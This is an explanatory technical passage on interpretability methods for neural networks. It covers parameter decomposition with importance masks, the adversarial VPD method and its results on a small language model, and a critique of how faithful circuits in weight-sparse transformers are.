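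For example, a layer might output 2x₁ + 3x₂, with component A supplying the first term and component B the second. On the input (1, 0), the output is 2 and B contributes nothing, so B can have an importance of 0. On the input (1, 1), the output is 5 and B supplies 3 of it. If B's importance were 0.4, an r of 0.5 would give it a mask of 0.7 and reduce the output to 4.1. Across all values of r, the output would range from 3.2 to 5, so B needs an importance of 1 to keep the output at 5 for every r.

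Checking every r is impossible because there are infinitely many values, so a small network for each component learns to predict g from the component's response to the input. Training adjusts the components and these predictors together to reduce a weighted sum of four losses:

1. Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. (This differs from a circuit's faithfulness, which concerns outputs.)
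2. Stochastic reconstruction is the difference between the original output and the output under random masks, averaged over the draws. One draw per training step was enough.
3. Layerwise reconstruction is the same difference with masks in only one layer at a time.
4. Importance minimality is the sum of g^p over all components, for some p above 0.

Without the last loss, the predictors could give every component an importance of 1 and reproduce the network perfectly. The weight given to this loss therefore affects which components count as important. In the example, lowering B's importance from 1 to 0.4 on the input (1, 1) reduces the penalty by 0.6 when p = 1, but raises the expected squared error from 0 to 1.08.

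Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, each of a different input. The method found 100 components in the matrix leading into the neurons, one for each function, and each component was spread over many neurons. But the result depended on the size of the minimality penalty. When the penalty was too small, several components were important for the same function. When it was too large, importances fell well below 1 and the masked network reproduced the original poorly.

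### Components that cancel

Completely removing all the unimportant components is only one of the combinations the masks allow. Suppose a network outputs 2 + 5x₁ − 5x₂, with component A supplying 5x₁ and component B supplying −5x₂. On the input (1, 1), A and B cancel, so removing both leaves the output at 2, but removing only A changes it to −3.

| Strength of A | Strength of B | Output |
|---|---|---|
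| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 5.5 |

If the experimenter removes both components, or weakens them by the same fraction, the output never changes and neither seems to matter. If their strengths vary independently, the output is 2 + 5(r_A − r_B), which has an expected squared error of about 4.2. Random partial ablation therefore assigns high importance to both components.

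Under the stricter rule, two components can be important even when the network gives the same answer without them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, defend this rule because they think explanations of different inputs should fit together. On the input (1, 0), the correct output is 7 and A is necessary. An experimenter could drop both components for (1, 1) and keep only A for (1, 0). Each choice gives the right answer separately, but a network that keeps only A for both inputs gets (1, 1) wrong.

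The stricter rule also excludes decompositions that merely memorize answers. Suppose ten components each produce the correct output, 1, on each of ten similar inputs, and a leftover component produces −9 so that all the components add up to the original weights. The decomposition labels a different one of the ten as important for each input. Removing everything else leaves an output of 1, so each component seems to specialize in one input. But removing only the leftover gives an output of 10, which shows that this specialization is spurious.

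### Choosing the worst ablation

Random masks can also miss a dependence that complete removal would reveal. Suppose eight components can each do a job alone, and the output is their total strength, capped at 1. If all eight have an importance of 0, removing them all reduces the output to 0. But eight random strengths add up to less than 1 in only one of 40,320 draws on average, so random masks would almost never lower the output.

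The 2026 paper introduces a successor called VPD, short for adversarial parameter decomposition, which searches for harmful masks as well as drawing random ones. Developed mainly at Goodfire, it repeats these steps during training:

1. Predict every component's importance at each position in the text.
2. Run the network with the masks that the current r values produce.
3. Calculate how changing each r would affect the difference from the original output, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.
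4. Move the r values in the direction that increases the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.

The search can't weaken a component with an importance of 1. In the example with eight copies, the search would lower all eight strengths towards zero, and training would then raise the importance of at least one copy. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without this adversarial training, a search could find masks that made the network's predictions worse than random.

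VPD's training loss has five terms.

| Loss | Purpose | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Preserve the output under masks chosen to do harm | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Preserve the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Use few components on each input | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Split components that combine unrelated jobs | 0.0001 |
| Leftover size | Make the components add up to the original weights | 10,000,000 |

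The frequency term is needed because one component can contain two mechanisms that rarely operate together. A component that is fully important at eight positions has the same minimality penalty as two components that are each important at four. The frequency penalty for a component important at n positions is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n), which is about 25.4 for the single component and 18.6 for the pair, so training favours the split. The method also treats any difference between the original weights and the sum of the components as a leftover component with an importance of 0, so the search can remove this component too.

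### Stopping the search from exploiting noise

An unrestricted search would reject decompositions that most researchers would accept. Suppose 100 components are unused on an input but each still adds a small error, +0.1 for half of them and −0.1 for the other half. The errors cancel when all the components are present, and random masks typically leave a total error of about 0.3. A search that keeps only the 50 components with positive errors produces a total error of 5 by adding up small errors, without finding a mechanism that the network uses.

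Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate VPD with one r for each component, shared across a batch of texts. If the signs of the errors vary at random between inputs, the mask that produced an error of 5 on one input typically produces an error of about 0.7 on another. A shared mask causes large errors across the batch only if the flaw it exposes recurs on many inputs.

Training uses an approximation that takes less compute. Each place in the batch keeps its own r values from one batch to the next while the text changes, and the search updates them three times per batch. The researchers acknowledge that this search could get stuck on poor masks, so they evaluate with fresh r values and more steps.

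The restriction suits the way researchers expect to use the components. For example, they might erase a model's knowledge of biology by ablating the components that matter for it. A change in the model's answers on many unrelated topics would then matter much more than an effect on one sentence whose errors happened to line up with the mask.

### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on The Pile, a large text dataset. They allowed 38,912 components across 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 remained in use after training. At each position in the text, an average of 205 of these had an importance above 0. The table gives the model's loss on new text, without the leftover component.

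| Components kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 |
| All components, with random masks | 2.84 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

Keeping only the components with an importance above 0 raises perplexity by about 26%. This increase is small for a model that has lost about 98% of its working components at each position, but it is not trivial. The original model had already reached the resulting loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

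Adversarial masks did much more damage. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gave 67.2. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete robustness desirable, because of the noise problem, but they suspect much greater robustness is possible. They haven't settled how much is enough, and suggest judging it by the ablations researchers are likely to perform.

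The components often spanned several attention heads. One component in the second layer affects what several heads attend to, and ablating it greatly reduced their attention to recent words. Isolating one head at a time would have divided this function among several units.

In "< u , v >", the original model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing either of two components in its blocks of neurons lowered this to 0.158 or 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Adding the two individual losses in log-odds predicts 0.048, so the components contribute almost independently on this prompt. The model switched to other closing marks and similar symbols, which suggests that it still had information that something was open, but not which kind of bracket to use. This is evidence of a fairly specific function, though from a single prompt.

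Some tests gave weaker evidence that VPD had found the network's natural units. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the best-matching components had an average cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained components. They doubt that a network must have only one correct decomposition. Redundancy could partly explain the low similarity, as it did for the varying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found. More encouragingly, the number of components in use stayed about the same when Bushnaq's team allowed half, twice or four times as many.

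They also edited one component so that the model would finish emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but a conventional method trained on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between making this change and preserving other behaviour. They chose emoticons because several components seemed to deal only with them.

The method also takes a lot of compute. The dimensions in the paper imply that the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues list larger models, better searches and better importance predictors as future work. They also lack a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

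### Are weight-sparse circuits faithful?

A small circuit can pass both usual tests, one that keeps only the circuit and one that removes it, and still leave out much of what the network does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* relies on those two tests. For that paper, OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, with only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models.

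The researchers then looked for circuits for 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they trained masks that either kept a node, such as a neuron, or fixed it at its average activation. The training minimized both the error on the task and the size of the circuit. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar overall performance. One circuit uses 12 nodes and nine connections to choose the quotation mark that closes a string.

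Keeping only a task's circuit preserved performance on that task, and deleting the circuit from the intact model severely reduced performance. The researchers therefore describe the circuits as necessary and sufficient.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that circuits chosen by masks without an adversarial search are likely to be unfaithful to the network's computation, a criticism it directs at a large fraction of the research on circuits. The criticism also applies to the method used on the weight-sparse models, which tests nodes by deleting them but doesn't search for harmful combinations of the nodes left outside the circuit.

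For their main evidence, the VPD researchers looked for the components that predict "her" in the sentence "The princess lost her crown." They first used only masks that kept the selected components and removed the rest, then added random and adversarial masks. The intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

| Search method | Components selected | Only these kept | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
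|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without random or adversarial masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | under 0.0005 |
| With random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six components form an easily understood circuit. Some carry information that the subject is female, and others respond to "lost" by promoting a pronoun. They are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress other parts of the model that would predict different words. When all those parts are turned off, leaving out the suppression makes the circuit look better than the intact model. The random masks didn't reveal this problem either.

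Even the circuit of 150 components is incomplete. The model assigns "her" a probability close to 1 when all other components are ablated, but that probability falls below the intact model's under adversarial masks.

The bracket example shows that keeping only a circuit can be misleading. Removing a group of attention components from the intact model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same group from a circuit of 158 components, with everything outside the circuit turned off, left the probability at about 1. Under adversarial masks, removing the group lowered the probability to 0.021. The group was therefore necessary only when competing activity was present.

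The removal test on the weight-sparse circuits doesn't fully answer the criticism. Removing just one of the six components in the princess circuit changes the intact model's top prediction from "her" to "his". An incomplete circuit that passes an isolation test can therefore also pass a removal test, because it can contain some of the parts that the intact model needs.

Other evidence supports the weight-sparse circuits. One circuit decides whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that extra text would dilute the signal, and the unpruned model did fail on longer lists. A circuit that only produced the right answers would not have led them to this failure.

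Sparse connections may also leave fewer opportunities for interference. The main parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. An adversarial test could keep the 12 nodes active and search for the combination of other nodes whose ablation does the most damage. If performance stayed high, the criticism would be much weaker for this circuit. VPD's results on an ordinary language model don't show whether the criticism applies to a model trained to be sparse.

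The two methods also ablate differently. According to the VPD paper, scaling weights avoids having to choose a replacement activation. But a component that normally adds a useful constant will still seem important, as it would under zero ablation.

### One line or many paths

On the summed path from the ensemble to a single unit, the chosen unit has a mask of 1 and all the others share a mask of 1 − α. In a layer of 16 heads, the masks for the other 15 form a 15-dimensional cube, and the path follows one diagonal from the corner where all 15 are on to the corner where all are off. The cube has 32,768 corners, each a different combination of heads switched on or off. Random partial ablation samples masks throughout the cube, and an adversarial search looks for the most harmful masks.

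If two of the 15 heads cancel, as in the example with A and B, the diagonal gives a flat curve. Testing other points shows that the output depends on the balance between them. If the isolated head's ability survives a thorough search of the cube, the experimenter can be more confident that it doesn't depend on silencing particular heads that interfere or keeping particular heads that help. The diagonal, though, shows how performance changes as one chosen head takes over, and the experimenter can compare that curve across tasks. A component's importance shows whether an input requires it, but not what it does.

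Testing more of the cube also creates more chances to activate a hidden pathway, so a failure doesn't prove that the silenced units normally interfere. If the cancelling components A and B belong to one mechanism, the experimenter can give them the same mask, which rules out the harmful combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues note that VPD may be stricter than necessary because it groups components only after testing them separately.

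Neither method checks every combination. The α path stays on its diagonal. Random draws cover very little of a large cube, and an adversarial search can stop at masks that are worse than their neighbours but not the worst overall. In the language model that VPD decomposed, about 9,767 working components have an importance of 0 at an average position, which gives more than 10^2,900 combinations even if each component can only be on or off. The damage was still increasing between 160 and 320 steps, so the figure for 20 steps is far below the maximum.

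For 16 heads, an experimenter could add an adversarial search to the sweep with moderate extra compute. They would keep each head in turn at full strength and spend 20 steps searching for the most harmful strengths of the other 15, using the same strengths for all test examples. This would take 320 search steps per task, each requiring a forward run and a gradient calculation, compared with 161 forward runs for the original sweep. They would then measure the damage on new examples. If the worst strengths found did little more harm than complete isolation, cancellation among the other heads would be unlikely to explain the curve. If they did much more harm, the experimenter could switch the other heads on and off one at a time to find the source.
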